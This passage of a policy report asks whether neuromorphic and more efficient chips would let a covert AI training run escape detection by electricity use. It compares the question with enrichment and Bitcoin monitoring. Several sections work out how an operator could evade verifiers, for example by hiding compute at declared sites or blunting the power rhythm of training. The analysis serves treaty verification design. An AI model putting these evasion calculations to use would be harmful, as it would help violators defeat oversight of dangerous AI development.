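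The comparison is similar for complete systems. At its rated speed and 30 kilowatts, the NorthPole rack performs 2 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.5 trillion when its share of server, network and storage power is included, and the newer chips in the Abilene example perform about 2.4 trillion. NorthPole is made with an older manufacturing process, so a modern version would probably be more efficient.

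Any large energy savings from neuromorphic hardware on language models would come from skipping work or from running closer to its peak speed than a GPU does to its own. Both depend on the model and the number of users. Independent laboratories could help measure these effects, but so far the chips' developers have produced most of the evidence. The rack paper's researchers all work at IBM, two of the four on the Loihi 2 paper have ties to Intel Labs, and several who ran the SpiNNaker2 language model helped design the chip.

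### The distance to frontier models

The model on Loihi 2 has 370 million parameters and the one on the NorthPole rack has 8 billion. Companies rarely disclose the size of their best models, but Patel and Singh cite reports of a trillion parameters or more. They conclude that no neuromorphic chip today can run a frontier model, and that the largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models companies deploy.

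Larger models could run on more chips connected together. DeBole and colleagues describe how OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters, could run on 440 NorthPole cards in two racks, but they report no speed or power measurements for it. At the same ratio of cards to parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 3,700 cards in 13 racks, which could fit in a data center. Long conversations would be a bigger obstacle, because the 84 cards in IBM's test could hold only about 57,000 tokens across all users, and people now give models single documents longer than that.

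Some estimates also suggest that savings shrink as models grow. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) converted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a spiking form. The estimated energy use of its attention blocks, which relate each word to earlier ones, fell by 85% in the smaller versions but only 65% in the largest. The larger versions needed more time steps to represent the same signals. These estimates are based on operation counts, which have the weaknesses already described, and they exclude the rest of the model.

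A spiking language model can use more energy than a conventional one if it doesn't run on a neuromorphic chip. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compared a spiking model with 194 million parameters to a GPT-2 model of about the same size on an ordinary Nvidia gaming GPU. The spiking model was four times slower and used about three times as much energy per token, 2.8 joules against 0.9. The estimate is rough because it uses one power reading after each run, but the higher energy use isn't surprising, since a GPU saves little energy when units are silent. To save electricity with spiking models, an operator would have to replace the chips as well.

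### Training

Almost all these results are for inference. Vogginger and colleagues list NorthPole, TrueNorth (IBM's older neuromorphic chip) and Tianjic as unable to train networks. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 can, and researchers have trained small networks on such chips, including the pole-balancing program. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model on one. Even for NorthPole's 8-billion-parameter model, IBM had to do the fine-tuning on eight H100 GPUs, for up to two weeks, so that the model would work with numbers with fewer bits. For now, a company planning a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have to use GPUs or similar chips, so the run would use as much electricity as a verifier expects.

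### What is installed

The biggest neuromorphic machines are research systems, and they use very little power by data center standards. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories since 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion artificial neurons. In the language test, each Loihi 2 chip drew about 1 watt while reading. At that rate, Hala Point's chips would use about 1.2 kilowatts, roughly as much as one H100 with its share of a server. The computers that feed it data would add to this.

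China's Darwin Monkey has 960 chips and more than 2 billion neurons, and it draws about 2 kilowatts, according to Patel and Singh. Researchers at Tsinghua University have also put Tianjic chips into servers. Neuron counts don't translate into FLOP, and a neuron in a brain simulation does a different job from a unit in a language model. The first SpiNNaker machine in Manchester has about a million processor cores, and its designers built it to simulate the brain in real time.

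SpiNNaker2's designers say its chips can form systems of up to 10 million cores, which would take about 66,000 chips. At the full speed that Scholze and colleagues measured, a system that size would draw around 150 kilowatts and do about as many 8-bit operations per second as 150 H100s. It would be one of the largest neuromorphic computers ever built, with about 3% of the capacity of the 5,000-chip cluster that worries Scher and Thiergart.

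The NorthPole rack uses far more electricity than Hala Point or Darwin Monkey, but its 30 kilowatts are only 0.02% of the example site's IT power. IBM calls the rack a research prototype but has connected it to watsonx, its commercial AI service, where people can use its model through the same web interface as IBM's other models. DeBole and colleagues describe the rack as ideal for business AI in existing data centers because it needs no liquid cooling or extra power supply. This is a vendor's claim, and the paper doesn't show that any data center replaced GPUs with the rack or used less electricity as a result.

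### Claims about data centers

In 2024, Vogginger and colleagues wrote that commercial AI data centers had not adopted neuromorphic hardware. They saw no physical obstacle, since researchers had fitted five systems into standard server racks. The problem was mostly software and demand. Each chip has its own programming tools, and the chips ran few of the models that data centers use. Vogginger and colleagues also wanted to include results from commercial suppliers such as BrainChip, Innatera and SynSense, but found no public tests that met their criteria.

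Two years later, Patel and Singh still described the technology as a research direction, not yet a competitor for mainstream language models. They say IBM has moved NorthPole toward production. BrainChip has raised money to run models with about 1.2 billion parameters on its Akida chips, but this is the company's own target, and the models would run inside devices instead of data centers. They could reduce data centers' electricity use by taking over work that people now send there, but there are no measurements of that either.

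The best argument for neuromorphic chips in data centers is their low idle power. User requests rise and fall through the day, and Vogginger and colleagues suggest that operators could put the chips to sleep when demand is low. SpiNNaker2 draws less than a quarter of a watt when its cores are asleep at low voltage. But the servers around the chips stay on, as the NorthPole measurements show, and GPU operators can fill quiet hours with non-urgent work. A data center would have to run the same service on neuromorphic chips and GPUs for weeks, and meter both, to find out which uses less electricity.

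## How far would an efficiency gain weaken detection by electricity use?

Researchers have measured widely varying energy savings on neuromorphic chips, but none in training a large model. We can still calculate how a given saving would affect detection by keeping one training run fixed and changing only the efficiency gain g, the factor by which the new hardware reduces the energy needed for the same work.

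### One training run at different efficiencies

Suppose an operator wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP within 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips have to perform 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14, so the operator needs about 32,000 of them. Each draws 1.3 kW, including its share of the servers, network and storage, so together they draw 42 MW before cooling.

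Hardware with an efficiency gain of g would draw 42 MW divided by g. The table compares the results with two sizes that matter in a search for undeclared sites. The first is 10 MW, which only about 500 data centers exceeded in the 2023 count. The second is 500 kW of installed IT power, the EU's reporting threshold.

| Efficiency gain | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^27 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
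| None (H100s) | 42 MW | 420 MW |
| 2 | 21 MW | 210 MW |
| 10 | 4.2 MW (below 10 MW) | 42 MW |
| 100 | 0.42 MW (below the EU reporting threshold) | 4.2 MW (below 10 MW) |
| 1,000 | 42 kW (below the EU reporting threshold) | 0.42 MW (below the EU reporting threshold) |

The smaller run would fall below 10 MW at an efficiency gain of about 4 times and below the EU's reporting threshold at about 84 times. The larger run would fall below the same two levels at gains of 42 and 840 times. At a gain of 1,000 times, the smaller run would draw about as much power as 40 American homes, based on the rough figure of a million homes per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

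The evidence for the lower rows is much weaker than for the upper ones. The largest measured saving on a language model was about 25-fold, for inference, compared with an almost idle H100. Nobody has tested the claim that training could become 100 or 1,000 times more efficient.

An operator can also reduce the power draw by taking longer. The run on H100s would need about 10 MW if it took a year instead of 90 days, and a tenfold efficiency gain would reduce that to about 1 MW.

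### A smaller site for the same compute

A data center that uses less power also needs less of the equipment that analysts look for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names cooling as a key reason that outsiders can find large data centers, because chillers are hard to hide. The cooling towers in the Omaha example could each remove about 30 MW of heat, so the run on H100s would need two of them. After a tenfold efficiency gain, it would need about a seventh of one tower's capacity. If each backup generator supplied 3 MW, the number of generators would fall from sixteen to two.

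Analysts would also lose signs that a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations at Huawei's Horinger AI data center in Inner Mongolia partly from the colored streaks that moving cooling fans leave in satellite images and from water vapor above the cooling towers. A site drawing 0.42 MW might need no cooling towers.

An efficiency gain would also make grid records less useful. In the earlier example of a substation supplying 300 MW, a verifier could explain the known demand to within 2%, or 6 MW. The run on H100s draws 48 MW with overhead and would stand out clearly, but an eightfold gain would reduce its draw to 6 MW, no larger than the error. Across a region that draws 10,000 MW, a 2% error is 200 MW, which hides this run even without a gain. The run of 10^27 FLOP draws 480 MW and would stand out there until the gain reached about 2.4 times.

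The chip count and floor space might not shrink as much as the power use. Neuromorphic chips hold little memory and some are slow, so an operator might need more chips and racks than with GPUs. The building could be large but have a small power connection and little outdoor cooling, so from above it would look more like a warehouse than a data center.

### Not knowing which hardware is inside

The table assumes that the verifier knows g. If the verifier knows the power draw but not the hardware, the same electricity could support very different amounts of compute. Ordinary chips already differ enough to cause this problem. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), uses between 0.6 and 0.8 kilowatts each, a range that comes from differing estimates of its computing. Epoch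 AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the site 946 MW. Epoch AI's trends page lists 1.5 million H100 equivalents there, while its *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.2 million.

A verifier who assumed that Horinger does as much computing per watt as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.3. The gap exists because Huawei makes its own chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's CloudMatrix system draws 559 kW, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's comparable system, and needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same computing. Chinese customers accept the lower efficiency because they cannot buy Nvidia's systems and electricity in China is plentiful. Efficiency also doesn't necessarily improve with time. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents on 351 MW in early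 2028, or about 2.5 kW each.

One building at Horinger started up in June 2025 with an estimated 42 MW of IT power, the same as the example run. The table shows how much computing 42 MW could support with different hardware. The last two rows are hypothetical and use the newer chips as the baseline.

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100 equivalent | H100 equivalents on 42 MW | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
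| Huawei chips, Horinger | 2.2 | 19,000 | 152 days |
| H100s | 1.3 | 32,000 | 90 days |
| Newer Nvidia chips, Abilene | 0.8 | 52,000 | 56 days |
| Ten times as efficient as Abilene | 0.08 | 520,000 | 6 days |
| 100 times as efficient as Abilene | 0.008 | 5,200,000 | 13 hours |

Without neuromorphic hardware, the number of H100 equivalents that a given amount of electricity could power varies by a factor of less than three. If the verifier cannot rule out an efficiency gain of g from such hardware, that range becomes g times wider, even if the site doesn't have any.

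The uncertainty also makes it harder to clear innocent sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the chips at Abilene needed at least about 11 GWh, so a verifier could clear any site that averaged less than about 5 MW over 90 days. If the site might contain hardware ten times as efficient, that limit falls to 0.5 MW. At 100 times, it falls to 50 kW, and almost any server room would be under suspicion.

Large declared sites have a related weakness. If a share f of a site's electricity goes to the new hardware and the rest goes to the old, then:

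total compute = compute on old hardware alone × [(1 − f) + f × g]

With f at 1% and g at 100, the expression in brackets is 1.99. The operator of a declared 42 MW site could therefore nearly double its compute by moving 1% of the electricity to new hardware, without changing the meter reading. Adding the new hardware on top of the existing load would raise the reading by only 1%, far less than the normal variation in a data center's load. Either way, the operator could hide the extra compute at the declared site and wouldn't need a secret building.

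An inspector who identified the chips would narrow the range, but less than with GPUs. A GPU's peak speed sets an upper limit on its compute, but a neuromorphic chip's energy saving depends heavily on the workload, and varied from four to 152 times in the car-steering test. A verifier would therefore need to know something about the model and how the operator ran it, which power monitoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

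### Losing the training rhythm

The third way to weaken detection affects the site-level meter, which detects the rhythm of chips training in step. Kimpson and colleagues say their method detects synchronous training. If neuromorphic chips trained a model in synchronized steps, their power draw might rise and fall too. If each chip instead adjusted its own part of the model whenever a signal arrived, the site would have no common step for the meter to detect.

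Nobody seems to have done a large training run on neuromorphic hardware whose power use could have been recorded, so it is unknown which of these would happen. The smaller power draw follows directly from the arithmetic, but the loss of the rhythm is a plausible guess based on how the chips work.

The rhythm could be weaker even with synchronized steps. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, each chip draws a constant 250 watts plus up to 850 watts for its work. Communication phases reduce the draw by about 30% of that 850 watts, or nearly a quarter of the total. On the Loihi 2 board that learned to balance a pole, almost 99% of the energy was static, so stopping the calculation completely would have cut the draw by only about 1%. The simulated meter has random errors of about 4 watts, or 0.4% of the maximum load, so a 1% swing would stand out much less. A large system that kept its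 chips busy would have a lower static share than this small test, and probably a deeper swing.

A training run that uses less power can also be harder to distinguish from other work at the same site. If the operator of the simulated site moved only the large job, which is 90% of the AI load, to hardware with a gain of 10, that job's draw would fall from 90 units to 9. The small jobs would still draw 10, so the large job would make up less than half of the load. At a gain of 100, its share would be about 8%, and the small jobs' rhythms would be stronger than its own. The published detection rates don't apply to a site with this mix of jobs.

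More efficient hardware would also make it easier to disguise a training run. Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective disguise required 93% to 267% more compute in small-scale training. An operator with H100s would need a longer run or a bigger site to supply that compute, and the extra electricity might attract attention. If the new hardware could run the same disguise, a twofold efficiency gain would offset the lower figure and a fourfold gain the higher one, so the disguised run would use no more electricity than an undisguised run on H100s.

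### When only part of the work moves

So far, all of a run's power draw has shrunk by the same factor. In practice an operator might move some work to new hardware and leave the rest on GPUs. If s is the share of the old draw that belongs to the work that moves, the draw changes as follows:

new draw ÷ old draw = (1 − s) + s/g

If 60% of the work moves to neuromorphic hardware that is 100 times as efficient, electricity use falls to 0.4 + 0.006, or about 41% of its original level. A gain of 1,000 would lower it only to about 40%, because the work left on the existing hardware uses as much electricity as before.

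| Share of old draw that moves | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 | Gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% remains | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 46% | 41% | 40% |
| 90% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 99% | 11% | 2% | 1% |

To bring the 42 MW run below 10 MW, the operator would have to move work accounting for at least 76% of the power draw to the new hardware, however efficient that hardware was. Getting below the EU's reporting threshold would require moving almost 99%.

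The formula also applies to the parts of a computer. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of the power in AI data centers to the processors. If an operator replaced the GPUs and everything else drew as much as before, at least 60% of the site's power would remain. Cooling would also shrink, since there would be less heat to remove. Leaving cooling out, the GPUs in the H100 example draw 55% of the IT power, so the remaining 45% would keep the site at about 19 MW. A chip with a thousandfold efficiency gain would not get the run below 10 MW unless the servers, network and storage around it also used much less power. The ordinary servers around IBM's NorthPole cards drew enough power to cause this problem even when idle.

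The effect on detection depends as much on which work moves to efficient hardware as on how much moves. Today's neuromorphic chips are better suited to inference than to training. Suppose the site with 100,000 H100s, which draws 130 MW of IT power, uses 60% of it for inference and 40% for training. If the inference moves to hardware that is 100 times more efficient, the total falls to about 53 MW, of which training draws 52 MW. The rhythm of training should then be easier to detect, because little other load obscures it. An efficiency gain therefore weakens detection much less if the efficient hardware cannot train models.

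### Ordinary chips get there more slowly

GPUs are also becoming more efficient, so a fixed power threshold would go out of date even without neuromorphic hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the improvement in leading chips at about 40% a year, which would give a tenfold gain in about seven years. But the same page also says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the 40% figure.

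Chips' raw speed has grown by about 1.6 times a year since 2015, faster than their energy efficiency. At that rate, speed would increase tenfold in under five years, but the electricity needed for the same amount of computing would fall by less, because faster chips also draw more power.

The growth of the largest data centers offers a separate check. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing per watt at those sites must therefore have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The table shows how long it would take, under each estimate, to reach a 4.2-fold gain, which would bring the example run below 10 MW, and a tenfold gain.

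| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to a gain of 4.2 | Years to a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend that Epoch AI uses to fill gaps in its data | 1.26× | 6.2 | 10 |
| Nvidia's A100 (2020) to its B200 (2024), about 3× | 1.32× | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Leading chips, 40% a year | 1.4× | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Record sites, 2024–2026 | 1.43× | 4 | 6.5 |

These periods start from the H100, a 2022 chip, so some of the time has already passed. With the newer chips at Abilene, the example run would need about 26 MW instead of 42. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve that to 13 MW. If ordinary chips became 40% more efficient each year, the run would fall below 10 MW in less than another year. The saving from shorter numbers won't repeat, since Epoch AI thinks developers had already made most of the easy gains from them by 2025.

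A rule could offset efficiency gains by lowering its power threshold each year. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a 42 MW threshold would fall to about 21 MW after two years and 8 MW after five. Chip makers publish the speed and power use of their products, so a verifier could keep the threshold up to date. As the threshold fell, the verifier would have to rule out more ordinary sites.

Neuromorphic hardware would be harder to allow for than the gradual improvement of GPUs. If one new product brought a tenfold efficiency gain, it would equal about seven years of GPU improvement, and a state that developed the chips for its own use would have no reason to publish their specifications. On present evidence, though, the gradual improvement is the more certain problem, because it is already happening in the chips that developers use for training.

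### Would developers spend the savings on more compute?

People often argue that efficiency gains don't reduce electricity use, because developers use them to train bigger models and serve more people. Economists call this a rebound effect. If they are right, the largest AI sites will remain easy to find whatever hardware they contain.

So far, AI's power use has grown even as its hardware has become more efficient. In September 2024, the largest known AI data center had the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s. By November 2026, the record was 1.5 million. Chips improved over that time, but the power capacity of the largest site still rose, reaching 1,037 MW at the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says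 that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, and that growth in model size has outweighed the savings from better hardware and software. Inference has followed the same pattern. The International Energy Agency reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while uses that need much more energy have become more popular.

An efficiency gain would have to be very large to make frontier sites hard to detect, because their power use is growing so quickly. With a tenfold gain, a 1,037 MW site would shrink to 104 MW if its operator bought only as much compute as it had planned, and that is still about the minimum size for Epoch AI's database. If the power use of record sites kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, they would be back above 1,000 MW in less than three years. Growth may be slowing, though, since the largest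 project on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, while doubling every ten months would give more than 3,000 MW by then. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a larger one could still be added.

The weak point in the reply is that it depends on efficiency and price improving together. For GPUs, computation per watt and computation per dollar have risen at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI chips still buys about the same number of watts, and electricity use has followed spending. If new hardware used less energy per computation but was no cheaper per computation, the same spending would use less electricity.

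Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the building, land and utility connections. If new hardware cost the same per unit of compute as GPUs but needed a tenth of the energy, and the $12 billion shrank in proportion to power use, the same computing would cost about $27 billion. A developer with $38 billion could buy 1.4 times as much compute, and the site would draw 140 MW instead of 1,000 MW. With a gain of 100, the developer would get about 1.5 times as much compute on only 15 MW. Savings on electricity would add little, because energy is a small cost next to hardware, as Ostrovsky notes.

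The result would be different if grid connections were the main limit. Ostrovsky describes them as a bottleneck that has driven AI companies to generate power on site. A company limited by power rather than money would fill its existing connection with the new hardware, and its site would draw as much power as before. But AI companies also say they can't get enough chips, and a new kind of chip would probably be scarce for some years. Spending would also have to keep growing at its recent pace to restore the old power draw, and that may not happen.

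An operator who is hiding a run may not use an efficiency gain to do more computing, however cheap computing becomes. A company in open competition wants the best model it can train, but a state that breaks a limit of 10^26 FLOP may want a model just over that limit, and would use better hardware to make the run harder to find. Scher and Thiergart also expect open and covert developers to behave differently. They think large training runs would take place in a few large data centers if there were no restrictions, but that a violator of an agreement banning such runs would probably train covertly across many sites. They conclude that a verifier might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

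As the largest sites grow, a run at a fixed computing limit becomes smaller relative to them. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days, so a hidden run of that size lasting 90 days would need about 2% of its computing capacity. With chips like those at Abilene, the run would draw 26 MW today, a fortieth of the largest site's power. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, it will draw about 16 MW when Fairwater is complete, less than a hundredth of Fairwater's power. Large open sites would remain visible, but observing them would reveal little about whether a small site was breaking the rules.

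A violator might also want as much compute as it could hide. If it could conceal 10 MW of IT power, H100s would give it 0.24 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A tenfold efficiency gain would raise that to 2.4 × 10^26, and a hundredfold gain to 24 × 10^26, almost five times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. This operator would use all the saved power for more compute, as predicted in the reply, but it would be no easier to find because it would still draw 10 MW.

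Regulators could raise the compute limit as the frontier grows, so that a forbidden run always needed a large site. If the limit rose fivefold a year and efficiency by 40%, the power needed to exceed it within 90 days would rise about 3.6 times a year. But such a limit would allow more powerful models every year, which would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to stop them. Better training methods are a reason to lower the limit, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and Thiergart list this progress among the main difficulties of verification. A regulator who responded by cutting the limit to 10^25 FLOP would have to find runs that draw 4.2 MW on H100s, the same power as a 10^26 FLOP run on hardware ten times as efficient.

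## What happened to energy-based monitoring when uranium enrichment and Bitcoin mining became more efficient?

Electricity use has also been a clue to uranium enrichment and Bitcoin mining, both of which later became much more efficient. Enrichment, which produces reactor fuel and bomb material, came to need about a fiftieth as much electricity, so hidden plants became harder to find by their power supply. Bitcoin mining became about 2.5 times as efficient in four years, yet its electricity use doubled.

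### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3–5% for power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. The first large enrichment plant, Y-12 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used magnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The United States abandoned the method because it used so much electricity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*. Gaseous diffusion, which pushes a uranium gas through membranes with microscopic holes, was the main method for decades but also used enormous amounts of electricity.

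Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. Diffusion takes 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment output, and a centrifuge takes 50, according to *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, a page on the French educational site La Radioactivité. Other published figures imply that diffusion uses 40 to 50 times as much. At full capacity, France's Georges Besse diffusion plant needed the power of three to four nuclear reactors. According to the same page, while diffusion was the only method available, its power needs put enrichment out of reach of medium-sized countries.

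The centrifuge plant that replaced Georges Besse had a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year by the end of 2016, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it would draw about 43 MW on average. A diffusion plant with the same output would draw about 2,100 MW.

A hidden weapons program can be much smaller than a commercial plant, which may fuel dozens of reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Nuclear proliferation specialists consider centrifuge plants harder to detect than diffusion plants because they use little electricity, give off little waste heat and take up little space. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, an analysis of Iran's program, warns that more powerful centrifuges would make secret sites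 smaller and easier to hide.

### How hidden enrichment plants came to light

High electricity use did not always reveal an enrichment program. In the 1980s Iraq secretly adopted the magnetic method that the United States had abandoned. The method was relatively simple, and Iraq could buy the magnet material without violating export restrictions. Foreign intelligence agencies failed to recognize the program before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they thought the method was obsolete. Inspectors uncovered it after the war with help from a defector.

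Public accounts of how the best-known secret centrifuge plants were discovered do not credit electricity records, though intelligence agencies may have had evidence that they did not disclose. An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in August 2002. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced in September 2009 that Iran had a second plant, at Fordow, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Their intelligence services had been watching the site. North Korea showed a centrifuge hall to visiting American scientists in November 2010.

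Pakistan adopted centrifuges while France and the United States still ran large diffusion plants. It based its first two models on early designs by Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The metallurgist A.Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs in the 1970s. France ran its diffusion plant from 1978 to mid-2012, and the last large American one, in Paducah, Kentucky, was due to close a year later, according to the uranium company Cameco. Even after Pakistan had centrifuges, a verifier who had studied only the largest publicly known plants would have expected a secret program to need a huge power supply. Similarly, a verifier could not assume that a hidden AI site used the hardware common in commercial data centers.

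### What inspectors rely on instead

At declared enrichment plants, inspectors check the plant's design, compare the uranium that goes in with what comes out, and use cameras, seals and samples wiped from surfaces. They can also measure the gas itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an instrument that works out how enriched the gas is from gamma-ray readings and an estimate of its density. The density estimate requires a pressure reading, which generally comes from equipment the plant's operator controls. To remove that dependence, the laboratory has worked on sensing the pressure from outside the pipe. Rahman and Tajdari's method for detecting AI training has a similar weakness, since it uses readings that pass through the operator's software.

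Even with access to a plant, the IAEA has to agree with the operator on what it may monitor, because operators regard almost everything inside as commercially sensitive. An operator could also misuse a small part of a large declared plant. Walker and Goldston (2017) simulated such misuse in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* and found that detecting it in time is a challenge at modern facilities. A declared data center that moved 1% of its electricity to much more efficient chips would pose a similar problem, because the violation would be small compared with the legitimate activity around it.

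For undeclared plants, governments and the IAEA depend more on intelligence, satellite images, environmental samples and records of who has bought specialized parts. None of these is certain to work. For example, centrifuge plants release little material into the air, which makes air samples less useful.

### Estimating electricity from Bitcoin's computation

Bitcoin is a digital currency that thousands of computers maintain together. Some of them, called miners, compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record. They combine the batch with a trial number and run the result through a standard function, which produces an unpredictable output called a hash. The first miner to get a hash below a set target wins new bitcoins and transaction fees. The network adjusts the target so that some miner wins about every ten minutes on average.

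Because the target and the timing of wins are public, anyone can estimate the network's hashrate, the number of hashes it computes per second. The hashrate was close to 800 quintillion at the time of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). But no register lists which machines do the work. An AI verifier with a power meter, by contrast, knows the electricity used but not the computation done.

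The Cambridge center publishes a daily index of Bitcoin's electricity use, based on this formula:

power = hashrate × energy per hash × overhead

Overhead is again the ratio of facility power to IT power. The index's authors have compiled a list of more than 100 mining machines and their efficiency. They narrow it down by assuming that miners don't run machines that cost more in electricity than they earn. The index's methodology page gives the default electricity price as five cents per kilowatt-hour, and the limit is then:

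highest profitable energy per hash = revenue per hash ÷ price of electricity

Suppose miners earn $40 million a day at 800 quintillion hashes per second, or about 58 cents per quintillion hashes. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys 11.6 kilowatt-hours, or 42 million joules. A machine that needs more than 42 joules per trillion hashes would lose money, so the index would leave it out.

The table shows three estimates based on the remaining machines for the end of January 2024. They come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024).

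| Estimate | Machines assumed | Overhead | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Only the most efficient available | 1.01 | 9.1 GW |
| Best guess | A mix of profitable models, with more weight on newer ones | 1.10 | 19.0 GW |
| Upper bound | Only the least efficient that still make a profit | 1.20 | 44.0 GW |

The upper bound is nearly five times the lower one. Overhead explains a factor of only 1.2, so uncertainty about the machines accounts for a factor of about four. The range was somewhat narrower for 2023 as a whole, with bounds of 67 and 240 terawatt-hours (TWh, or 1,000 GWh) and a best guess of 120.

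If the Cambridge researchers knew that miners drew 19 GW but did not know the hashrate, they would be in the verifier's position of estimating computation from electricity use. The same range of machines would put the hashrate anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 times their best guess. With the same uncertainty, a best guess of 10^26 FLOP for a training run would be consistent with anything from 0.4 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

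The range of estimates can be much wider while new hardware is replacing old. After 2012, miners switched from ordinary processors and graphics chips to chips built only for Bitcoin, which were orders of magnitude more efficient. O'Dwyer and Malone's 2014 estimate, listed in the methodology page's table of earlier studies, runs from 0.9 to 87.6 TWh a year, a factor of nearly 100. This is the closest precedent for the problem facing a verifier who does not know whether a data center has switched to a new type of chip.

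### Correcting the assumed mix of machines

The extreme cases are unrealistic, and the best guess has been much closer to other evidence, but the Cambridge researchers have had to correct it several times. They once used patterns in the winning trial numbers to estimate the share of two older machines. *Promoting Rigour in Blockchains Energy & Environmental Footprint Research* (2022) rated the index among the more careful analyses but found that this method greatly overstated the number of machines of the older model. The Cambridge researchers dropped the method and gave every profitable model equal weight instead.

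Giving every profitable machine equal weight in the index was also inaccurate. In 2021 mining was so profitable that old machines still counted, though miners were probably replacing them with newer ones. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, compared the index with sales records from Canaan, one of the three main manufacturers. Machines less than three years old made up 77.5% of the computing capacity that Canaan had sold since 2017, but only 59.3% of the capacity in the index. New weights raised the share in the index to 75.7% and cut its estimate of electricity use in 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh. Canaan accounts for less than a fifth of the market, so its sales may not be typical.

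The center later surveyed miners directly. Their average for June 2024 was 28.2 joules per trillion hashes, compared with 25.3 in the index, an error of about 11%. Individual firms ranged from 18.0 to 71.4. The survey covered 49 firms with 48% of the world's mining activity, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025). Sales records and cooperative operators therefore reduced a fourfold uncertainty to roughly 10–15%, but a verifier looking for a secret data center would have neither.

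The EIA had trouble even finding the miners. It identified 137 American sites from trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. It relied less on electricity data. The EIA saw generation rise sharply at five small power plants after miners arrived in 2021, but it had used press articles and company reports to connect mining to such plants. The agency ordered a mandatory survey of miners in 2024 and abandoned it after the industry sued.

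### Why efficient machines did not reduce Bitcoin's electricity use

From the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, the energy Bitcoin miners needed per trillion hashes fell from slightly above 60 joules to 23.7, but the hashrate rose by 455%, so annual electricity use went up by 111%. It has kept growing, from 138 TWh in June 2024 to an annualized rate of about 190 TWh in December 2025, according to preliminary Cambridge figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026).

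Bitcoin's design largely explains why more efficient machines have not reduced its electricity use. The network pays out a set number of new bitcoins however many machines compete for them. When machines become more efficient, mining becomes more profitable, so miners add machines. The network then makes mining harder, and each machine earns less. This continues until the cost of mining is close to the reward again. *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* (2021) concludes that more efficient hardware cannot reduce the electricity use of currencies like Bitcoin in the long term, because the upper limit on that use depends on the reward and the price of electricity, not on the amount of computing.

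No such mechanism forces AI companies to turn efficiency gains into more computing, though they have done so thus far. Their electricity use also has no ceiling like the one the mining reward sets for Bitcoin. Van Rooyen (2026) writes in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* that AI already uses as much electricity as Bitcoin, at the older figure of 138 TWh a year, and that nothing caps its growth.

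### How far the comparisons apply to AI

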